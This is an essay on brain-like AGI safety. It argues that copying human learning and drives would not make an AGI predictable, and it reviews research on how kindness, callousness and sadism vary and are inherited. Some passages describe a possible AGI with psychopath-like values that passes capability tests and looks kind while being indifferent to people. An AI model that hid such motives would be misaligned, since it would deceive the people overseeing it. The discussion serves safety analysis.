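# Human variation in values and the risk of drawing a single brain-like AGI from it

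## Brain-like AGI and the claim that humanlike means predictable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work people do, including long, open-ended projects such as founding a company or developing a new science. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would reach that level by using the learning and motivation principles of the human brain. Nobody has built one, so the people who study its safety reason from neuroscience, psychology and the general behaviour of learning algorithms. They disagree about whether resembling people would make such a machine more predictable than other AIs, and therefore safer.

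Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written the most detailed account of the idea. His introductory series has fifteen posts, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes its latest overhaul. By "brain-like" he means that the machine would run the same kinds of algorithms as a brain. He does not mean a scan of somebody's brain copied into software, which researchers call whole brain emulation. He also does not assume that the machine would want what people want, as he explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks learning and wanting come from different parts of the brain, so a builder could copy one part and leave out the other.

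### The two subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. He calls the parts that do the Learning Subsystem. They make up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Their outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. He calls the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The genome gives it specific instructions, such as to get goosebumps when cold, recoil from a precipice, and treat food as good when the body is short of it.

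The Steering Subsystem also trains the larger Learning Subsystem. Byrnes describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a learner comes to favour whatever earns it a high score. The reward function computes that score, and in a brain its components are the innate drives, which make some things rewarding and others aversive. Human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, yet humans learn to seek social standing and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to the rewards each animal receives. Similarly, the same software algorithm will master chess or Go depending on how it is scored.

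An innate drive is much cruder than a goal. Wanting to get out of debt is a goal, and it requires the concept of debt, which a person has to learn. The hypothalamus has no concept of "debt", "friend" or "fairness", so the theory has to explain how it can make someone ashamed of letting down a friend. Adam Marblestone describes the proposed explanation for general readers in *Asterisk*. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict, from the learned patterns in the cortex, what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Marblestone's example is a scientist who blunders in front of a colleague he admires. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents "scientist" or "admiration", but if thoughts of that sort have often come before an innate negative signal, the assessor learns the connection, and the thought itself becomes unpleasant. On this account, drives and experience together produce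 a person's values, and a change in either can change those values.

Marblestone supports the neuroscience with a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory requires a lot of specialised machinery. He also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company. He grants that nobody has fully worked out the Thought Assessors or the grounding of particular social instincts, either as biology or as algorithm. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to reject the theory's claim about the cortex, since they hold that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules. That dispute matters less here, because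 people differ in their values whether those values grow from a few dozen innate rewards or from a cortex full of inherited modules. The two-part picture does add a definite place where a programmer would have to make a choice.

Byrnes calls that place the reward function slot. Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have a line in the source code for the reward function and can write anything there. Byrnes argues that concern for justice will not appear on its own if the slot is left blank, just as MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. If the machine is to care about people, the slot must contain something that functions like the human social instincts, the innate drives underlying compassion, the wish for approval, spite and other reactions to people.

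A language model learns to predict text that people wrote and then produces text of the same kind. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that it largely acquires human habits and manners in the process. A brain-like AGI that observed the same people would learn facts about them, but it would want to behave as they do only if its reward function led it to.

### Why a humanlike mind might seem safe to forecast

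If builders succeed in giving a brain-like AGI human drives, there is a serious case that its behavior would be mostly predictable. People have always studied one another. They know what others want, what tempts and frightens them, and how they lie, and they have recorded much of this in law books, novels and child-rearing manuals. They have no comparable record of minds of unfamiliar design, and no experience of living alongside them. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that such an agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

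Bostrom also supplies the best argument that humanlike minds would be different. He writes that human beings form "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem far apart only because we judge by the differences among humans. Their brains have the same layered cortex and the same types of neuron. On this argument, a machine built on that plan would fall somewhere in the cluster, among minds we already know well. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, makes a related recommendation for AGI in general. It says expectations about AGI's safety should draw much more on what we understand of animals, and especially of humans, as the only general intelligence that exists.

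Someone can claim that a humanlike AGI would be predictable without believing that people are good. They can concede that people are greedy, ambitious and loyal to their tribe, and reply that these are old problems that societies manage with courts, contracts and elections. Familiar dangers are easier to guard against than unfamiliar ones. This version of the claim is plausible, and it is probably right if the alternative is the sand-counter.

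All human minds look alike on a broad enough scale, as Bostrom remarks. However, someone deciding whom to trust with a great deal of power is interested only in the difference between a kind person and a cruel one. Bostrom also notes that differences that look small in brain tissue can be functionally profound.

He does list inheritance from a human template among the ways to predict what a digital mind will want, but he is referring to whole brain emulation, and even there he cautions that copying or later enhancement might corrupt the template's values. An emulation would at least descend from one particular person, with a biography and acquaintances who could vouch for her. A brain-like AGI would inherit only the general design of the human species, which has produced everyone who ever lived.

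### Three things "predictable" can mean

Part of the claim's appeal comes from the word "predictable", which covers three sorts of knowledge that often come apart.

A bank that has lent money to a hundred thousand people can predict quite accurately how many will default next year. It knows the distribution, which is how a trait or a kind of conduct is spread across a population. The bank can prosper without knowing which borrowers will default.

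A shopkeeper who extends credit to a neighbour relies on knowledge of the individual. She has seen him pay his bill every month for twenty years and expects him to keep paying. She may know nothing about default rates and have no theory of honesty. Her confidence depends on his track record and on his circumstances staying roughly the same.

An engineer who understands the mechanism that keeps bridges standing can predict how an unbuilt bridge with a longer span or a new alloy would behave, because she knows how the materials and loads combine. Without that understanding, a thousand photographs of bridges would not help her much with a design unlike any of them.

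We know a lot about how values vary across people, and something about individuals once we have spent time with them. We know little about how drives and upbringing produce a compassionate adult or a callous one. The claim that a humanlike machine would be predictable relies on knowledge that is mostly about populations and old acquaintances, but the machine would be a single mind that nobody has met. To know what to expect of it, its builders would need either a long acquaintance with it, which they will not have on the first day, or an understanding of how its values formed.

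Knowing the distribution of human values gives useful odds on what values a mind will have. The bank can rely on odds because its gains and losses average out over many loans. A man who lends his entire savings to one stranger faces the same odds but could lose everything. The builders of the first brain-like AGI would be closer to his position than to the bank's, because they would get one mind from a process that could have produced others with different values.

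### The easy argument and the hard one

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes draws a closely related distinction between two ways of trying to make a brain-like AGI safe. On the "controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the AGI should try to do and build it to do that. On the other path, they reverse-engineer the drives that underlie human sympathy and conscience, presumably remove some of the nastier ones, and install the result in a "social-instinct AGI". The designers would not know this AGI's particular goals in advance, so their confidence would have to come from the process that produced those goals, which in humans sometimes leads to altruism.

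Byrnes sets out two types of argument that would justify that confidence. The easy one starts from the premise that the AGI is inside the human distribution in every respect, so everything we observe in human behavior will apply to the AGI as well. He calls this type reliable, provided one can get it. The hard one starts by working out exactly how innate social instincts combine with life experience to form moral intuitions. Designers could then say which features of the drives and of the training have which effects, and choose them to get a character they like. Byrnes does not supply that understanding, and leaves a placeholder for a "whole, yet-to-be-written, textbook".

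The hard argument requires knowing the mechanism, while the easy one tries to rely only on knowing the distribution. Byrnes abandons the easy argument because he thinks its premise is false. He expects the machine's upbringing to be unlike any child's and thinks neuroscientists are unlikely to recover the human drives completely. That leaves designers with the hard argument. Inspecting the machine's internals and testing it in a closed environment could add some evidence, but he doubts that these would be enough by themselves.

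This objection doesn't address the inference from "humanlike" to "predictable". A reader could still conclude that all would be well if neuroscientists copied the drives perfectly and the machine had something like a human childhood. Byrnes opens the passage by observing that humans are not all alike, then moves on to his doubts about the premise, but the observation weakens the argument more than he shows.

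Even if a brain-like AGI matched some possible human being in drives, experience, intelligence and everything else, this would show only that it had *some* human character. To conclude that it was safe, its designers would also have to assume that *every* human character would be safe in its position. Nobody believes this. Some people risk their lives for strangers and a few enjoy hurting them, so "everything we see in humans" cannot all be true of one mind. An AGI that matches a possible human could therefore have the character of a cruel one.

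Trying to make the machine intelligent would not rule out a mind without the usual social instincts either. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes recalls getting to know a couple of people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. (Psychologists would speak of psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion and disregard for others.) They understood language, mathematics and technology, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers did not move them. Byrnes says he would not hesitate to call an AI that could do everything they could do AGI. His evidence is anecdotal, but one clear case is enough to show that general intelligence does not require the usual social instincts. A team could therefore build a machine that lacked them, see it pass every test of ability, and truthfully report that it fell within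 the human range.

The easy argument seems stronger than it is, probably because a version of it works so well in daily life. When we see a colleague being kind, we conclude that she is kind. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says this inference works because practically everyone has innate social drives, so kindness is seldom part of a ruthless scheme. The inference depends on a base rate, which is how common a trait is before one knows anything about the individual. It fails with the people we would most like it to identify. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and, by his account, only made them better at faking it.

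A defender of the easy argument could reasonably reply that most people are not cruel, so a mind from within the human range would probably not be cruel either. This is a better argument than the original claim that whatever is true of people would be true of the machine, but it is a different one, because it leaves some risk of a cruel machine. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how common indifference and cruelty are among people and on how much harm a machine with those traits would do.

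The defender might also propose to avoid the bet by modeling the machine on the kindest people available. The builders would then need to know which drives and experiences made those people kind, which brings back the hard argument. Human variation, though a problem for the easy argument, helps somewhat here. People who had similar upbringings and turned out differently, or who share their genes and grew up apart, are among the few sources of evidence on how drives and experience combine.

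## How widely people differ in kindness, selfishness and cruelty

Economists measure how kind or callous people are by giving them money and watching how they share it. Psychologists rely more on questionnaires and clinical interviews, and a few have sought out people who did something very rare, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Together, these methods give rough base rates for the human range of kindness and callousness, though nobody designed them to predict a machine's character.

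### Dividing money with a stranger

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the "dictator", a sum of money and lets them pass any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. The two usually never meet, so a dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments from 25 years of research. The dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average, but few gave close to that. Slightly more than a third gave nothing, about one in six gave exactly half, and about one in twenty gave the whole sum.

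Sex, one obvious way to group the players, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much dictators give. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) used the raw data from 53 studies, covering 15,016 people, and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men. That gap is 0.16 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individuals stray from the average. One standard deviation must therefore have been about 25 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gift.

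The percentages also depend heavily on the set-up. Giving drops by about half when the procedure hides each dictator's choice even from the experimenter. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify the recipients and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52 per cent, and about 40 per cent of dictators gave more than half. Some versions let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and found that this option clearly reduces giving, though Engel had reported no significant effect. Perhaps some people give a little in the ordinary game only because giving nothing is the meanest option, and feel no such pressure when they could take money instead.

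The games are better evidence that people differ a lot in the same situation than of how many people are kind or selfish. A third of players in the dictator game gave nothing, but that doesn't mean a third of people are selfish by nature, and some of those who gave were probably less kind than they looked.

### Cooperating with others

Much ordinary kindness depends on what other people do, which the dictator game leaves out. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 of a token to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6 overall. The group therefore earns the most if everyone contributes everything, even though each member earns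 more by contributing nothing.

Each player filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every average amount that the others might contribute. The experimenters then picked one player in each group and used her table to set her actual contribution, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The groups played only once, which removed any motive to build a reputation. About a third of the players were free riders, who would give nothing whatever the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though most of them gave a little less than the others did.

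Those shares came from only 44 students. In 2018, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 later studies that had used the same method with about 7,000 people in total. They classed about six in ten as conditional cooperators and about one in five as free riders. People who gave generously no matter what the others did were very rare.

The most common disposition in these games is therefore to cooperate if others do. A conditional cooperator will look generous among generous people but will soon look much like a free rider among free riders. An observer who saw her in only one of those groups could easily mistake her response to the group for a fixed trait.

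A third kind of test, for what psychologists call social value orientation, can distinguish motives that neither game can. Players make a series of choices about how to allocate points between themselves and a stranger. Suppose a player can choose 480 points for herself and 480 for the stranger, 540 for herself and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for herself and 80 for the stranger. A prosocial player takes the equal split, an individualist takes the 540, and a competitor takes the 480 and 80, giving up 60 points to finish further ahead. Winton Au and Jessica Kwong reviewed 47 studies of this sort in 2004 and counted about 46 per cent prosocial players, 38 per cent individualists and 12 per cent competitors.

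Someone merely indifferent to the stranger would have no reason to choose as the competitors did, because they gave up points of their own to leave the stranger worse off. Only points were at stake, so many of them may have treated the test as a contest to win, which makes the 12 per cent weak evidence of spite in ordinary life. Still, their choice shows that a scale from selfish to generous has to extend below zero, to include people who count another's loss as a gain.

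### Callousness

Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary much more. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients and found only 15 usable studies, with 16 samples and 11,497 people. Their combined estimate was 4.5 per cent, but the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent. The estimates below come from their analysis. The 95 per cent interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

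| Samples | Estimated prevalence | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Hare checklists | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The low figure of 1.2 per cent comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and its shorter versions, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare and his colleagues developed. A trained assessor interviews the person, consults any available files, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. Most researchers call a total of 30 or more out of 40 psychopathy. Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and some items cover juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and how many kinds of crime a person has committed. A cold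 and manipulative accountant who has never broken the law gets no points on those items. Hervey Cleckley, whose description from the 1940s shaped the modern concept, insisted that many psychopaths are not criminals at all.

Most of the higher figures come from questionnaires that people fill in about themselves, and they depend heavily on the cut-off. Several research teams counted anyone who scored at least two standard deviations above the norm. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 2 per cent of people will pass that line whatever the questionnaire measures. The 21 per cent figure comes from a survey of 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals that set the line at one and a half standard deviations, which about 7 per cent of people would pass on the same curve. These professionals did score unusually high, but it is misleading to say that one in five is a psychopath.

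The type of sample seems to matter even more than the instrument. When Sanz-García and colleagues put both into one analysis, sample type remained a significant predictor of prevalence, while the instrument fell just short of significance. They advise caution about the organisational figure, which rests on 668 people in three studies. They think boldness and charm may help callous people get ahead in some occupations, but they find the high rate among students harder to explain.

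Two studies of ordinary adults support the lower estimates of how common psychopathy is. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) assessed 638 people in private households in Great Britain with a short version of the checklist. Even at the lower cut-off, which researchers use for possible cases, they put the rate at 0.6 per cent, and most people showed none of the traits. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) translated the main theories of psychopathy into combinations of ordinary personality traits and applied six definitions to 682 people. About 0.55 per cent, or roughly four people, met the stricter criteria and 1.65 per cent met the looser ones, with no significant difference between the sexes. Psychology students had recruited the participants from among their relatives and friends, so people with no warmth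 and few friends might have been less likely to be invited.

The best estimate is probably that about one in a hundred adults in the general population has clinical-level psychopathy. The rate is much higher in prison. In the Psychopathy Checklist's North American reference samples, 15.7 per cent of male prisoners and 10.3 per cent of female prisoners reached the standard cut-off. Marked callousness below the clinical threshold must be more common than one in a hundred, but how much more depends on where one draws the line.

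### Enjoying cruelty

A callous person doesn't mind if others suffer, while a sadist enjoys it. The two traits can occur together, but someone who is merely indifferent to pain will inflict it only when it is useful, whereas a sadist may do so just for the enjoyment.

In a study published in 2013, Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tested whether a mild, everyday form of sadism could be observed in a laboratory. They asked about seventy students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting a hand in ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a convincing crunch, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs from harm. Slightly more than a quarter of the students chose to kill the bugs themselves, and these students scored higher on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses than those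 who chose other jobs.

We can't tell from that quarter how many people are cruel, because many people kill insects without a thought, and some of the students may simply have hated cleaning toilets. The researchers' second experiment is better evidence, because the victim was a person. Students could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this took no effort, those with high scores for sadism, psychopathy or other dark traits did it more. The researchers required some students to finish a tedious task before each blast, and only the sadism scores still predicted who would do it.

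Effort is a sensible test of enjoyment because people rarely work for something they don't want. The study supports the idea that some people in the normal population have an appetite for hurting others, which is distinct from not caring about them. It doesn't show how common that appetite is. The participants were students, the harm was a burst of noise, and the researchers set out to show that the trait predicts behaviour, which doesn't require knowing how many people have it. Even the rough figures for how common psychopathy is are better established than any estimate for sadism.

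### Giving a kidney to a stranger

At the kind end of the distribution, researchers can count deeds. A non-directed kidney donor has a healthy kidney removed and lets doctors give it to someone the donor has never met. NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025), the official count for the United Kingdom, shows 61 such donations in the year to March 2025. In a population of about 69 million that is a little under one per million people. The rate in the United States is almost the same, according to Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*. (Their article prints the figure with a per cent sign, which would mean about three donors a year in the whole country. It makes sense only as a plain fraction, which gives about 290.)

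If the rate stayed the same throughout an 80-year life, about one person in 14,000 would donate a kidney at some point. Many other people are just as kind but will never donate, because a donor also has to be healthy, know that such donation is possible, and live where a hospital will perform it. They may show their kindness in ways that no registry counts. The British count fell from 96 in 2019/20 to 34 the following year because of the pandemic, not because people had become less kind.

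To find out what sets such people apart, Rhoads and colleagues recruited 347 people who had made an unusual sacrifice for others, and 207 controls from the local community. The largest group, 132 people, had given a kidney to a stranger. The others had given a kidney to someone they chose, donated bone marrow or part of their liver, worked for organisations such as Doctors Without Borders, or won a medal for risking their lives in a rescue. Everyone completed about an hour of personality tests.

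Honesty-humility, which reflects unwillingness to gain at others' expense, distinguished the altruists most consistently. Five of the six groups scored higher on it than the controls, and the exception was a group of only 12 liver donors. Four groups also reported less personal distress, the tendency to become upset for oneself in an emergency. No other measure, including those of empathy and risk-taking, separated more than three groups from the controls. As a check, the researchers compared the altruists with 5,000 samples, matched for age and sex, from a database of several hundred thousand people. Honesty-humility was again the only one of the six broad personality dimensions that clearly set the altruists apart.

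A smaller set of participants, 217 altruists and 58 controls, took a test of social discounting. They imagined a list of the hundred people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100. They then made a series of choices between keeping money and giving it up for someone at a particular place on the list. For most people the amount they will give up falls steeply at first and then levels off, according to the formula

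v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where v is the amount they would give up for person N, V₀ is the starting amount, and k sets how quickly concern declines with distance. Take invented numbers, with V₀ at $80. Someone whose k is 0.05 would give up $40 for person 20 and about $13 for person 100. Someone whose k is 0.01 would still give up $40 for person 100.

The second pattern resembles that of the kidney donors. Abigail Marsh, the psychologist who led an earlier study, said in Georgetown University's account of it that donors will sacrifice as much for their hundredth-closest person as most people will for their twentieth. In the formula, that corresponds to a k one-fifth as large. The donors judged social distance much as everyone else did, but they cared more about people they knew to be distant. In the later study, liver donors, aid workers and both kinds of kidney donor discounted less than the controls,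 but the results for rescuers and marrow donors were too uncertain to show a difference.

All these people took the tests after their good deeds, and someone who has given away a kidney may come to think of herself as unselfish and answer accordingly. This problem affects the money choices less than the questionnaires, but it affects both. Even so, the results are evidence against the suspicion that extreme altruists only want admiration. When the researchers asked two groups of about 200 Americans each which traits would distinguish such altruists, neither group predicted the pattern, so people may be worse at recognising exceptional kindness than they think.

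### Differences within countries and between them

Perhaps the spread comes mainly from pooling people from different cultures, and people within any one society are much more alike. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this by surveying 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a representative sample from each. To measure altruism, the survey asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything back, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or its local equivalent. The researchers chose these questions because they predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

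Average altruism was highest in the United States, Canada and Australia as a group, at about a quarter of a standard deviation above the world average, and lowest in Eastern Europe, at about a fifth of a standard deviation below it. The difference in altruism was statistically significant for 80 per cent of all pairs of countries, but with about a thousand people per country, even a modest difference can be significant.

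Differences between countries accounted for 12.3 per cent of all individual variation in altruism, 12.0 per cent in willingness to return favours, and 7.0 per cent in willingness to take revenge or punish unfairness. The rest was variation among people in the same country. Knowing which country someone lives in would reduce the standard deviation of their likely altruism scores by only about 6 per cent.

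Some of the variation within countries must be noise. When respondents misunderstand a question, their errors add to the differences among individuals but mostly cancel out in a national average. But even if half of the total variation in altruism were noise, countries would account for only about a quarter of the rest. Similarly, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found in 2011, using international surveys of broader values such as tradition, power and care for others, that people within a country differed far more on most values than national averages did.

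It is uncertain which societies are more generous. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that Engel's meta-analysis found that players in dictator games gave more in less developed countries, while other research links larger offers to greater involvement in markets. In the survey by Falk and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa scored slightly below the world average for altruism, and South Asia and East Asia slightly above it, a pattern that doesn't fit a simple rise or fall in altruism with wealth. The large variation among neighbours is much better established than any ranking of nations, and a single town probably contains most of the human range apart from its rarest extremes.

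### A continuum with more than one dimension

People do not come in separate kinds, although words such as "free rider" and "psychopath" suggest that they do. The question of how many are dangerous therefore has no definite answer in the way that the number of people with a given blood group does.

The evidence mostly suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. Statisticians have looked for a natural break in the scores between psychopaths and everyone else, and Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that the literature generally favours a continuum. They also note that psychopathy scores correlate with ordinary personality traits, such as low modesty and low concern for others, and that questionnaires written for the general public detect the same tendencies as the checklist used in prisons. On this view, a psychopath has an extreme combination of traits that everyone has to some degree.

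Extreme kindness appears to lie on the same continuum as psychopathy. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, altruists scored lower than controls on psychopathy, especially on meanness and other measures of emotional coldness. They were more concerned about harm but valued loyalty to their own group as much as controls did, so their concern for strangers did not seem to come at the expense of the people around them.

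Labels in the economic games are also partly a matter of convenience. A person who contributes one token when the others contribute twenty is hardly different from a free rider, yet may be put in another category. The free riders who write zero in every row of the table do form a distinct cluster, but this could be because the game doesn't allow negative contributions, so people with quite different attitudes may all choose zero.

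If people vary continuously from kind to cruel, then any estimate of how many are cruel depends on the cutoff. Estimating the chance of getting a dangerous mind therefore requires deciding how callous is too callous, which depends on what that mind can do.

A single scale from cruel to kind would leave out too much, because people who score well on one measure don't always score well on another. In a 2014 study, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, including about four months later, but their cooperation was unrelated to their willingness to punish people who broke the rules. Falk and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. Average altruism was strongly correlated with average willingness to return favours, but had almost no relation to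 average willingness to take revenge. A generous person can also be vindictive, and a test of generosity won't detect that.

Even related measures predict each other only moderately. Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman pooled 82 studies in 2009 and found a correlation of about 0.3 between social value orientation and cooperation in games like the public goods game, which means that one accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. Outside the laboratory, Falk and colleagues found that their social measures predicted donating, volunteering and helping strangers in almost all countries, so the measures are unlikely to be mere artefacts. They work well for comparing large groups, where small errors average out, but much less well for judging whether a particular person is kind.

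### Behaviour under ordinary restraints

The sums in most of these games would buy a meal or two, and the 1,000 euros in the global survey were hypothetical. Small stakes can make people look more or less generous than they are. Sharing fairly costs a player little when the sum is small. But a player who keeps ten dollars instead of sharing it with an anonymous student may see the choice as only a game, and might still give up a lot to help a neighbour in real trouble.

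Donating a kidney was a serious sacrifice, but the burden fell on the donors themselves. Doctors also screened them first, and the people around them could refuse to help or try to talk them out of it. Their example is good evidence that some people will make a large sacrifice for a stranger, but much weaker evidence about how those people would treat strangers who had no way to resist them.

Measuring the callous tail poses the opposite problem. Adults in the community live among relatives, employers and police who can retaliate, so a calculating person has good reason to behave. The checklist relies partly on a record of misconduct, so it may miss callous people whom those threats have deterred. In a dictator game the recipient can't retaliate, but the dictator still chose to take part in a university experiment, usually knew that someone would see the result, and then returned to ordinary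 life among other people. Nobody has measured how kindness and cruelty are distributed among people who have a great deal to gain and nobody to answer to.

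## How temperament and upbringing produce the differences

Even neighbours who grew up under the same laws and went to the same schools differ greatly in how much they care about other people. Researchers look for the causes in temperament and upbringing. Temperament is the lasting, partly inherited differences in how people react and what they find rewarding, and upbringing is the life experience that shapes a mind. The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to supply a reward function in place of innate drives, and training data and a training environment in place of a childhood.

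### Separating genes from homes

Parents usually give a child both genes and a home, so either could explain why a cruel father has a cruel son. Comparing twins helps separate the two. Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds normally grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the most likely reason.

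The usual calculation divides the variation in a trait into three shares. A is the share associated with genes whose effects simply add up. C, the common environment, is whatever makes children who grow up together alike. E is everything else, including illness, luck, friends whom only one twin has, and errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have all of C but only half of A. The correlations between twins should therefore be

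r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

and A is twice the difference between them.

*The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports twin correlations in British seven-year-olds for callous-unemotional traits, the childhood counterpart of the core of psychopathy. The correlation was 0.65 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins. Twice the difference is 0.56, so genes account for about 56 per cent of the variation. Subtracting 0.56 from 0.65 leaves 9 per cent for the environment the twins share, and the remaining 35 per cent is due to everything else. The full statistical model gave nearly the same results: 59, 7 and 34 per cent.

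The same calculation gives an impossible result in the researchers' other sample, 598 pairs from poorer neighbourhoods in Michigan. The correlations there were 0.46 and 0.20, which makes A 52 per cent and C minus 6 per cent, and a share of variation can't be negative. Chance could produce such a result in a sample of that size, and so could genes that act in combination. Fraternal twins share half their genes but only about a quarter of all *pairs* of genes, so identical twins will be much more alike than fraternal twins in a trait that depends on combinations. In his essay *Heritability*, Byrnes discusses the problem and suspects that combinations matter a great deal for personality.

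Critics of twin studies object that parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, so the method may attribute effects of parenting to genes. Some researchers have tested this by studying twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist whom Byrnes quotes at length, thinks these tests generally support the method, though he advises against worrying about the second decimal place of its estimates.

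Adoption studies provide an independent check, because adoptees get their genes from one family and their home from another. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* summarises a study of 18,070 adoptees by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, based on official registers. Criminal behaviour in biological relatives the adoptee had never lived with predicted the adoptee's conviction, with an odds ratio of 1.5 (1 would mean no association). For criminal behaviour in the adoptive family, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.4, so the home mattered too. Adoption studies have their own flaws, because agencies don't place babies at random and the biological mother provides the prenatal environment as well as genes.

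Heritability is the share of the *differences* within a given population that goes with genetic differences, so a heritability of 59 per cent doesn't mean that genes made 59 per cent of any one child's callousness. Genes build our arms, yet the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because most people who lack one lost it in an accident. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined the reverse case, a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, and researchers running a twin study would correctly find those scores heritable. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, think the term is so misleading that researchers should stop using it. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns more mildly against treating heritability as a biological constant that only needs to be measured accurately. It is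 still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether ordinary differences between homes go with differences in character.

### Kindness, values and callousness in twins

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined decades of twin research, covering more than 14 million pairs and nearly 18,000 traits, and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Kindness is also partly heritable. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) followed British twins whose parents rated how considerate and helpful the children were. Between ages two and seven, the share of the differences explained by genes rose from about a third to about 60 per cent, while the share explained by the twins' common environment fell from nearly half to almost nothing.

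David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) had adult Swedish twins play a dictator game and found that genes accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in giving. Genes probably account for more of the variation in generosity itself, because a single decision about a small sum is a poor measure of generosity, and twin studies count measurement error as part of E, the environment that twins don't share.

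Genes and upbringing both influence broader values. Genes account for about 40 per cent of the variation in political attitudes. In research that Byrnes cites, upbringing strongly influenced which party or church people belonged to but had little effect on how conservative they were overall. For example, someone raised among Catholics will probably call himself a Catholic for life, but his upbringing has less effect on what kind of Catholic he becomes.

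The best-known result on callousness comes from Essi Viding and colleagues, in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers selected 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 standard deviations or more above average for callousness, roughly the top tenth, and measured how much closer to the average the other twin scored. If genes matter, fraternal co-twins should score closer to the average than identical ones. The researchers used the gap to estimate the heritability of being in the extreme group, which was 67 per cent according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*. They also compared badly behaved children who were callous with those who were not. Genes had an extremely strong influence on the callous children's bad behaviour, and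 the environment the twins shared had none. Both had a moderate influence on the bad behaviour of the other children.

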